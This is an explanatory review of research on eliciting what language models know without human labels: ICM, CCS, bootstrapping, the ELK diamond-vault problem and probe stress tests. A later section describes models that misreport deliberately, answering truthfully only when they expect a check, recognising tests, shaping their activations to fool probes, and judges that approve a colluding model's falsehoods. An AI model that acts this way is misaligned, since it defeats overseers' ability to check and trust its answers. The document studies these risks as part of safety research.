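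When the second commenter applied ICM to everyday moral dilemmas, the model described one of its two groups as restraint and principle and the other as assertive risk-taking. He compared this to PCA. On TruthfulQA, the model described its groups as factual statements and myths, which is much closer to what a developer would want.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in their summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that people still have to describe the task, because ICM itself gives them only limited control over what the model learns.

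### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model. The first and revised versions of their paper use different Claude models and reach different conclusions.

In the first version, ICM used Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained an initial reward model on these, used it to label the rest of a collection of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained the final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

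They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human preference labels beat the human-supervised one in 60% of comparisons. But the judge was the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result shows only which assistant's responses that model scored higher more often. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

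The revised version switches the assistant to Claude 4 Sonnet and compares reward models based on that model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also uses a variant of ICM that handles longer texts. This variant splits the examples into several groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one group, and uses that copy to relabel the omitted group. After doing this for every group, it retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the process. When labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to fit.

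| Reward model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | Compared with 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | ICM slightly better |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | Human labels better |

ICM is most useful here when human labels are scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2 points for Haiku and 6 points for Sonnet. But the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM. Much of the difference came from two difficult parts of RewardBench. On one of them, which tests mathematics, the model trained on human labels scored 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. Sonnet evidently learned something from the human labels that it did not get from its own. These results are less favourable to ICM than those in the first version, though the researchers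 still expect unsupervised methods to win on tasks where future models far exceed human ability.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which tested whether ICM's elaborate search was necessary. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with ground-truth labels. If these accuracies were 50% and 70%, a method that reached 60% would close half the gap.

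The simplest method was to put a few statements with random labels in the prompt, which closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of correctly labelled examples. The examples show the model what kind of task it faces and how to answer, even though random labels carry no information about which statements are true.

On GSM8K, random labels helped only up to a point. Accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. To go further, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping:

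1. Ask the model to label some statements without any examples.
2. Put eight of those statements and their predicted labels in a new prompt, half of them labelled true and half false.
3. Use this prompt to label a different set of statements.
4. Repeat with the new labels and a longer prompt.

They also enforced the logical rules between rounds. On Alpaca, for instance, they compared the model's confidence that response A was better with its confidence that B was better, and labelled as true only the claim it was more confident in. This corrects for a model's tendency to answer "True" to everything.

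| Method | Share of gap closed with examples in the prompt | Share of gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The combined method never calculates mutual predictability, but may increase it indirectly because the model chooses each new label to fit earlier ones. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's first predictions, with the logical rules enforced, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on ground-truth labels, but it was not enough on TruthfulQA.

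Part of the original gap came from a small formatting error in Wen and colleagues' code, which ended prompts with a space. Llama's tokenizer usually joins a space to the word after it, so a separate space is rare in the training text except before a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model might continue with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space raised accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more with the random-label method. The error may have lowered ICM's scores too, so the published figures are not a fair basis for judging ICM better or worse than these baselines.

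On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples. They were not sure why this was higher than the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. Correctly labelled examples raised accuracy to only 78%, so ICM had little room to improve it.

The formatting error also weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments that Llama had not simply memorised the benchmarks. They pointed out that its accuracy without examples was close to guessing, but a poor prompt can lower the score even if the model has seen the answers. Their other arguments still apply, including that they had turned the original questions into a different kind of task.

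### How the TruthfulQA rule leaks information

Shrivastava and colleagues found a more serious problem in the TruthfulQA experiments, where the logical rule was based on the ground-truth labels. Wen and colleagues summarize the rule as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being correct, but the rule used in the experiments required two answers to a question to have the same predicted label if and only if they had the same true label.

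One example asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which the benchmark counts as false. An ordinary logical rule would allow all four to be false or any one to be true, which leaves five possibilities. The rule in the experiments allows only two, all true or all false. The model may be unsure about Saint Petersburg, but it only has to recognise that London is a capital to label all four correctly. The four answers also contradict each other, which makes "all true" even less likely to be chosen.

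This rule gives the search information that no one would have about unanswered questions. It probably raised ICM's score on TruthfulQA, but it can't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found only a moderate loss when they removed the logical rules. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule for their consistency methods to make the results comparable, so those figures have the same flaw. Bootstrapping without any logical rule also brought TruthfulQA accuracy closer to the level of ground-truth labels, which is better evidence that the model can separate myths from facts.

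### Can other researchers reproduce ICM?

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on two tasks, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

Stopping the Alpaca search at 75% would have given a good result, but a developer without labels would have no obvious way to know when to stop. This failure resembles the collapse in majority voting, but it happened while the search was still choosing labels, before any fine-tuning.

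The cost of the search makes such problems harder to investigate. Each time ICM considers a new label, it has to recalculate the probability of every label already in the set, which takes one run of the model per label. Adding the hundredth label therefore takes about 100 runs, and adding the thousandth takes about 1,000. The total for n labels is roughly

1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n²/2

This comes to about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560, so ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many runs. These are minimum figures, because the search often processes a statement more than once and the prompts also grow longer. The first version of the ICM paper reported only two to four runs per label. The revised version gives the same numbers but calls them iterations, each involving many runs.

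Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with the larger Llama on four powerful processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, and the time it needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

Two later studies did get ICM to work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to moral judgments with four open models, using samples of the data because of the cost. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on a collection of everyday moral judgments. On a second benchmark, fine-tuning on ICM's labels was about as good as fine-tuning on human labels for most kinds of question. Questions about which outcome is more pleasant were harder, and on these the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 52% to 60%.

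Another of their results is less convincing. They tested whether models affirm that various groups have certain human rights, and ICM reduced the error rate from 12% for the base models to 4%. But the expected answer appears to be "True" for every statement in this test, so a search that tends to give all statements the same label could do very well without any better understanding of human rights.

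Mahbub and colleagues also found that ICM labels worked about as well as real survey answers as examples in the larger Llama's prompt. On a collection of international opinion surveys, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM labels and 71.2% with survey answers. On American surveys, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. A smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM labels than with no examples on three of the four tasks. Results also varied by country, with no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and a loss for Brazil.

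For Nigeria, adding four human labels on the questions where the model was least certain raised accuracy by 33 points, to 70%. Four labels on randomly chosen questions raised it to only 42%. The search may have settled on a coherent but mistaken picture of Nigerian opinion that a few well-chosen labels could correct.

These studies show that ICM can work outside the original team's experiments, but they are weak evidence about truth. Their answer keys record what people believe or approve of, so a model that reports common opinion would be marked correct, though it would fail on TruthfulQA.

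### Larger datasets and repeated relabelling

Wen and colleagues' main experiments used a small part of the available data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on ground-truth labels rose by roughly 10 points. Their unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to 50 to 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size.

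A few thousand correct labels may mainly bring out what a model already knows, while tens of thousands may also teach it something new. A model's own labels can't teach it anything new. The Claude 4 Sonnet results are consistent with this, since that model also gained more from a larger number of human labels than from its own.

The collapse probably comes from repeated relabelling. In these experiments, the model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated parameters. A set of 2,560 examples gives five such rounds in each pass, while a set of 30,000 gives about 59. If one round makes the model slightly too inclined to answer "True", or to rely on an irrelevant feature, the next labels will contain that bias and training on them can strengthen it.

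Labelling all the examples once, before training, prevented the collapse. But it did not make the larger datasets more useful, and with one method it gave clearly worse results on small datasets than relabelling did. Relabelling can therefore help for a few rounds, because a better model produces better labels. If it continues, it can do harm. The scalable version of ICM also relabels its data repeatedly, but each copy of the model labels only examples it was not trained on, which may reduce the risk.

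The successful experiments had favourable conditions. Shrivastava and colleagues note that their datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, clear correct answers, and no feature more prominent than the one they wanted to find. Canavan and colleagues argue that such datasets can make unsupervised methods look more reliable than they would be in practice.

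## What besides truth can satisfy these objectives?

CCS can find the wrong feature, voting can reward an error that the model makes consistently, and ICM can produce labels that are coherent but mistaken. In each case, a set of false answers scores as well as the true ones, or nearly as well, so the training signal does little to favor the truth.

### When two sets of answers score the same

A self-supervised objective scores every possible set of answers. If two sets get the same score, which one training reaches depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. This bias comes from such things as the starting model, the size of the training steps and how prominently the model represents each feature.

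CCS is an extreme case because a probe for any yes/no feature can get a perfect score, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. Of the features a model is likely to represent, what people believe is the strongest alternative to the truth.

"Say what is true" and "say what people believe" give the same answers to most questions. If people are right about 95 of 100 training questions, only the other five could distinguish the two, and a self-supervised objective has no answer key for those five.

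Human labels would make this worse. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a single wrong label is enough to make "say what the questioner thinks is true" fit the labels better than "say what is true". If every label is right, both rules fit and training could produce either. Removing the labels therefore stops training from rewarding human errors, but doesn't make it discourage them.

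### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system guards a diamond by operating the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if the system took a given sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

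Some of these actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. The search could choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. People see only the video, but the predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure what happened. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly:

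- The **direct translator** finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that information into words. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
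|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

If training includes only the first two kinds of case, both reporters have the same loss. If it also includes the third kind and the trainers are fooled, the human simulator has the lower loss.

Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person stage a theft that fools the others and then label it correctly, which would penalise a reporter that simulates the people who were fooled. But a reporter could instead simulate someone who checks for every trick a person could think of, and would fail only on tricks that nobody understands. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that does its own reasoning instead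 of reading what the predictor has worked out. Such a reporter may answer human-level questions well, but this ability won't carry over to harder ones.

The problem seems at least as serious for language models. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that a model is especially likely to learn to predict human answers if its task already involves predicting people, as it does for a base model. However, CCS and ICM do not learn from human labels, as the reporter in the vault does, so nothing directly rewards them for copying people. They would find the simulator instead of the truth only if it were more consistent or more prominent.

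### What can be proved

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a network of variables, some of which the evaluator cannot observe. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and an "evaluation simulator" is a system that always gives that guess.

Their two main results are:

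- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds if the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally.

For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of simple programs as working or faulty. For these programs, "Is this program correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers. The answers differ when the model is given a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

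The argument also applies when the evaluator isn't a person, as in a judge loop. There, a model can satisfy the objective by giving whatever answers the judge would approve, even if they are false. This happened in Zhou's experiment, where training made the models better at convincing the judge but no better at arithmetic.

The second theorem shows that training may fail, not that it probably will. It applies only to methods that don't distinguish between systems whose answers score equally well, so it doesn't cover methods that choose between them by also looking at the model's internal calculations or by favouring simpler solutions. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method could work in every case at perhaps 50%, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a method.

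Christiano and colleagues examined whether a penalty for complexity would favour a direct translator over a human simulator. It might, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor is very large and uses unfamiliar concepts, the dictionary could become more complicated than the model of a person. A linear probe is too simple to simulate anyone, but if the language model already computes what people would believe, the probe can read that off.

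### Can consistency checks tell them apart?

People's beliefs are often inconsistent. Someone may believe both that a broken mirror brings bad luck and that objects have no influence on luck. A reporter that copies such people will sometimes contradict itself. True answers never contradict one another, so a penalty for inconsistency should favour the truth.

But a reporter doesn't have to copy a real person. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an "idealized human" who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and answers every question from those updated beliefs. Suppose such a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond will stay in the vault, a 9% chance that a thief will take it in plain view, and a 1% chance that a thief will take it and fake the camera image. If the camera still shows the diamond, only the first and third possibilities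 remain. The probability that the diamond is there is now 0.90/0.91, or 98.9%, and the probability that it is gone is 1.1%.

These add up to 100%, so the consistency loss in CCS is zero. The confidence loss is 0.011², or about 0.0001. If a thief has faked the picture, the answers are wrong but still get the same nearly perfect score.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing answers across different situations. For example, two thefts might be almost identical, except that in one the fake picture tears and reveals the trick. A human simulator reports only that theft, which might make the developers suspicious. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, describe a related idea. If the camera shows exactly the same thing in two worlds, but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator must give the same answer in both. Developers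 could therefore reward a reporter for giving different answers. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers according to some other hidden fact, unrelated to the diamond.

A reporter might also learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some checks might be so hard to cheat on that answering honestly would be easier.

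The outcome could depend on how the training balances different penalties. Suppose that it penalises both inconsistency and the amount of computation a reporter needs, with these made-up values:

| Reporter | Inconsistency | Computation | Total | Total if inconsistency counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an ordinary person | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Copies a well-informed, consistent person | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
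| Translates the model's knowledge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With the original weights, the reporter that copies a well-informed person has the lowest total. Tripling the weight on inconsistency gives the translator a slightly lower total, but developers would have no obvious way to know which weight they needed.

Even a reporter that copies a well-informed person would be better than a model that repeats superstitions, because informed people know that broken mirrors don't affect luck. So consistency checks may help with popular misconceptions even if they can't make a model more accurate than careful people. But some of the strongest reasons for training without labels concern questions that people can't answer.

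### How many candidates are there?

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, is more optimistic. He argues that only a few features are likely to behave like truth across a wide range of questions. It helps a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it, but it seldom helps to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it. Researchers could search for one feature that obeys the logical rules, then for others uncorrelated with it, until they had a complete list. They would then need only a little more information to identify which feature represents truth.

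Suppose there are eight candidates. If four of them answer "yes" to a question and four answer "no", knowing the correct answer rules out four. A second question can reduce the remaining four to two, and a third can leave one. Eight candidates therefore need at least three yes/no checks, because 2³ = 8, and 1,024 candidates need at least ten. More checks may be needed if the candidates split unevenly. If only one candidate disagrees with the rest on each question, it could take seven checks to reduce eight candidates to one.

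Only a few checks are needed, but each has to be a question to which the remaining candidates give different answers and we know the right one. "Does breaking a mirror bring bad luck?" can separate the truth from popular belief, but not from what informed people believe, because informed people answer it correctly. For that, we would need a question that informed people get wrong and whose answer we know. If we are wrong about the answer, the check eliminates the truth and keeps candidates that contain our mistake.

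Even a few unreliable checks can often reject a true answer. If each check has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a true answer passes three checks 73% of the time and ten checks only 35%.

The TruthfulQA experiments have the same limitation. ICM's high score suggests that its labels reflect something more accurate than popular belief. But informed people wrote the answer key, so a model that reproduces informed people's beliefs would also score well.

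Burns suggests using questions on which people have no opinion, so that developers don't need to know the answers. A feature for what people would say should be close to 50% on these questions, while a feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100% if the model has worked out the answer. One commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong when they are missing an important fact, as they are in the vault. Burns replied that developers could choose questions on which people clearly have no view, and the commenter agreed that this might work. The method would still require a model that can answer questions people can't, and some other feature, such as what an overconfident expert would say, could also be close to 0% or 100%.

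Some answers also become available later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet in 1846. A question like this can't guide training while its answer is unknown, but the answer can later show which candidate was right.

### Did the model learn "true" from people?

The count includes truth as one of the candidates, but it may not be one. In an online discussion of CCS, a commenter argued that asking a model whether a statement is truthful is much like asking whether a person would think it is, because the model learned the word from human text. If so, pre-training has in effect already supplied human labels, and CCS will tend to work where human labels would. The commenter proposed comparing CCS with carefully made human labels on a subject where people are often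 wrong.

Burns partly agreed. He guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more. He expected much more capable models to represent their own view as well. He put the chance of this at about 75 to 80%, counting cases where developers would first have to adjust the prompt or the training.

The objection isn't decisive, because people also learn the word "true" from other people and can still use it to say that everyone has been wrong. A model can learn the same distinction if its training text makes the distinction useful. For example, separating what happened from what people expected helps a model predict text that reports surprising experimental results. But if nearly all the text on a subject repeats the same mistake, representing the truth separately is much less useful, as Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule suggest.

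High accuracy is weak evidence that the CCS loss itself has found anything, unless researchers compare it with the accuracy of random probes. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, calls the research direction interesting and promising, but thinks people often got "a bit carried away" with the original CCS results. He found that some probes with random weights could score highly once he had chosen which of their two groups to call true. A random probe that is right 30% of the time becomes right 70% of the time when its answers are reversed. If truth affects many of the numbers in a model's activations, a random combination of them may also pick up some of the difference between true and false statements.

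*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* points out that the misleading prompts made only one of the six models much less accurate, so it is hard to know whether CCS resists misleading text or was barely tested against it.

### Do probes find knowledge or a character's answers?

A better test needs a model that has the right information but gives wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained the name Bob.

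Bob's errors follow rules. When he checks sums, he accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 91 for 22 + 59 and reject 81. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words, even if the reviewer hated the product.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to follow either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly still identified the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The choice of layer therefore helped determine which one a probe followed when the training data fit both.

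In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and measured how often each probe scored a true answer above a false one. A probe trained to follow Bob did this 53% of the time, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts did it 87%. The table shows how much of this gap other probes closed.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions from both characters |
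|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 75% | not tested |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |

The supervised probe reached 79%, and it closed 89% of the gap when the questions were not restricted by difficulty. This is good evidence that a probe can recover information that a model's answers conceal, even on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

The results are less encouraging for unsupervised methods. Their main attraction is that they can train on questions that nobody has labels for, but doing so made both CCS and PCA much worse. The difference between Alice and Bob may have become a prominent distraction, like "Banana" and "Shed" in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. CCS was also sensitive to wording. With Mistral-7B, it closed 67% of the gap when all the prompts had the same format and none of it when the format varied. When the varied prompts all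 ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, it closed 52%.

CCS and PCA at least rarely switched to following Bob. When they did badly on his questions, they had usually also done badly on Alice's easy questions, so a developer could often have noticed the problem beforehand.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far outputs on a new question departed from this pattern. With the best probes, one of Bob's hard questions looked more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. This method could warn a developer not to trust an answer, but it might also flag something harmless but unfamiliar.

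These experiments don't test the main alternative to the truth, because Bob's rules are artificial and few people share his mistakes. Fine-tuning also taught the models to give correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth easier to find. Later tests have been harder for probes. Von Klinski and colleagues found in 2026 that many probes fail when a model plays a character whose false beliefs resemble those of real people.

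### What changes if the model misreports deliberately?

A human simulator reports what people would believe because that scored well in training. Its errors occur where people are wrong, and it is not necessarily hiding anything. A model that misreports deliberately could answer correctly whenever it expects a check and falsely when it doesn't. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a policy of this general kind, which answers well only because this serves another purpose. Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem, because the model can try to do well on the new one too.

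This undermines tests that use questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives false answers to 1% of all questions. If developers check 300 questions at random and the model can't tell which ones they will check, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. If the model can recognise the checks, it can answer all 300 correctly, and the developers will catch none of its false answers.

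Agreement and consistency become less informative as well, because a capable model can give the same false account every time. In a judge loop, the judge might share the answering model's aim and approve its falsehoods. Methods that read activations have an advantage because they don't rely on the model's answers. But this advantage is limited, since Cooney's activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs.

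Suppose researchers have found one feature for what the model believes and another for what a dishonest AI would say, but don't know which is which. Burns thinks the lies might help tell the features apart. The two features disagree exactly where the dishonest AI would lie. To lie deliberately, the AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so its representations should make the disagreements easier to predict. Burns offers this only as a rough sketch.

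A commenter raised the more difficult possibility that a model might detect the test and produce only activations that match what a person would believe. A probe used after training would then find a human simulator that the model had created. The commenter concluded that developers would also need to check during training whether the model was starting to do this.

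## When can such training help, and how can one tell?

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a range of label-free methods on datasets that lacked the favourable conditions of most earlier experiments, and no method did well on every dataset.

### How the stress tests worked

The tests used two base models, the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which had to judge each statement without first writing out any reasoning. Some methods changed only the prompt, which contained no examples, examples with random labels, or examples the model had labelled itself through bootstrapping. The researchers used bootstrapping instead of the ICM search of Wen and colleagues, which needs much more compute.

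The other methods used probes. The researchers tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained with correct labels on a very easy task, recognising whether one number is larger than another. They hoped this last probe would also work on harder tasks. They used random probes as a lower limit, and probes and prompts with correct labels for the task itself as an upper limit.

Neither CCS nor PCA identifies which of its two groups is true, so the researchers chose the labeling that scored better. They also took activations from the layer where CCS had done best on ordinary GSM8K problems. Both choices require an answer key, so these probes would probably do somewhat worse in real use.

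### When something is more prominent than the truth

In one set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model saw two solutions to a GSM8K problem and had to identify the correct one. The researchers then added a distraction that had nothing to do with which solution was correct:

- **Sycophancy:** the prompt mentioned that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random.
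- **Punctuation:** one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** one solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 points with the altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features. They infer this from the same results, since they did not measure salience separately, but it agrees with the finding by Farquhar and colleagues that unsupervised methods pick up whatever is most prominent.

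A more realistic test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still matched the political labels better.

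The same thing happened with comments from news sites. Although the question was which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better. So a clear question does not ensure that a method's output will answer it, even when the prompt includes the words "factually correct".

### Training on only one kind of example

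A developer who wants to detect rare failures will usually have many harmless examples and few harmful ones. This imbalance should be a problem for CCS and PCA, because both subtract the average activations, which also removes information about truth unless the training set mixes true and false examples.

When Canavan and colleagues trained the probes only on correct GSM8K solutions, the probes got much worse, as expected. When trained only on incorrect solutions, the probes did about as well as with balanced data, or better, although by the same reasoning they should have got just as bad. The researchers call this surprising and offer no explanation. Perhaps wrong solutions range from near misses to obvious nonsense, so some variation in how false they look remains after the subtraction.

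The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the malicious ones, the agent downloaded and ran dummy malware while appearing to do an ordinary task. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rated a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 75%, and it did so only with the larger model, scoring 87% there and 67% with the smaller one. Its training did not include any command sequences, so the lack of malicious ones did not affect it.

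The methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a post about the same tests, attributes this to distracting features such as answer length. The data may also have made the task too easy in one respect. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly separate them without recognising malware.

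### Questions with no correct answer

A good method should also be unsure when a question has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat bearing arms as a fundamental right. They gave the mixture to the 70-billion-parameter model and calculated a "relative confidence":

C = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(m − n)²]

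Here Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the truth scores for mathematics and politics, and m and n are the average scores. These made-up scores show how it works:

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half 3, half 1 | Half −1, half −3 | 10% |

The method in the top row is confident only about mathematics, as intended. The one in the middle row is equally confident about mathematics and politics, and the one in the bottom row has mainly learned to distinguish the two subjects.

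None of the methods without labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked a correct GSM8K solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Bootstrapping treated all the politically liberal answers as correct, while CCS separated the two subjects. CCS's mistake may be weak evidence about real use, where questions seldom come from two such different sources. Bootstrapping's mistake is more worrying, because chatbot users do mix questions of fact and opinion.

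Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on a model's own labels. The Llama models date from 2024, and newer models that reason before they answer might resist some of the distractions.

### Why training on imperfect labels can help

Theory also gives reasons to expect success under some conditions and failure under others. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that a model trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the labels. The proof relies on neighbours, which are examples that small changes can make alike. A small change to an image might be a slight crop, and the equivalent for a claim would be a paraphrase.

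Suppose a model gives 20 out of 100 true claims the wrong label, and any group of these mistakes becomes at least five times as large once its neighbours are included. The 20 mistakes and their neighbours then cover all 100 claims, including the 80 with correct labels. Training penalises the model both for departing from the labels and for treating neighbours differently. If the model repeats all 20 mistakes, it must also get the other 80 claims wrong to treat neighbours alike, which means departing from 80 labels. If it corrects the mistakes, it departs from only 20, so the correct answers fit the faulty labels better.

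In general, the new model's error rate is at most

[2/(c − 1)] × (error rate of the labels) + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

Here c is the factor by which groups of mistakes grow, capped at 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. The other term, μ, is the share of examples for which a small change can alter the correct answer. In the example, c is 5 and the labels are wrong 20% of the time. If μ is 1%, the new model is wrong at most 10% + 2.5% = 12.5% of the time. The result requires c to be above 3 and fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong.

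A common misconception violates these assumptions. If a model accepts the mirror superstition in every wording, the neighbours of each mistake are also mistakes, so the group does not grow and no nearby labels support the correct answer. Developers also have to decide which changes preserve the truth of a claim. Adding "not" changes only one word but reverses the answer, so a careless definition of neighbours would make μ very large.

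Wei and colleagues also have a result for training without any initial labels. The model sorts examples into groups, keeping neighbours together and making each group reasonably large, which prevents it from calling everything true. The error rate is then at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1). If c is 1.5 and μ is 1%, the bound is 3%. But the groups are unlabelled, so "true" and "false" may be swapped, as with CCS.

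The theorem distinguishes truth from popular belief by assuming that each true group is well connected. True claims that most people reject must then have neighbours among the true claims that most people accept, so a model that follows popular belief has to treat some neighbours differently. If no small change connects the unpopular truths to the popular ones, the theorem does not apply. Wei and colleagues support their assumption with computer-generated images, and it is unclear how well it would hold for claims in ordinary language.

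Other guarantees have similar limits. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a guarantee for simple linear classifiers that adding unlabelled data will not make the original classifier worse. It assumes that, despite noise, each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but a model's label for a popular superstition may well be more likely to be wrong.

### Coherence as a guide to truth

A more recent theory, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, concerns the methods that look for answers that fit together. It defines the coherence of a list of answers as

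χ = Σ log₂ p(answer | question and all earlier answers)

χ is never above zero, and −χ is the number of bits needed to write down the list with the model's help. Answers that follow a pattern the model knows take fewer bits. The paper proves that repeated debate between two copies of a model searches for answers that are coherent in exactly this sense, and it treats bootstrapping and ICM as closely related methods.

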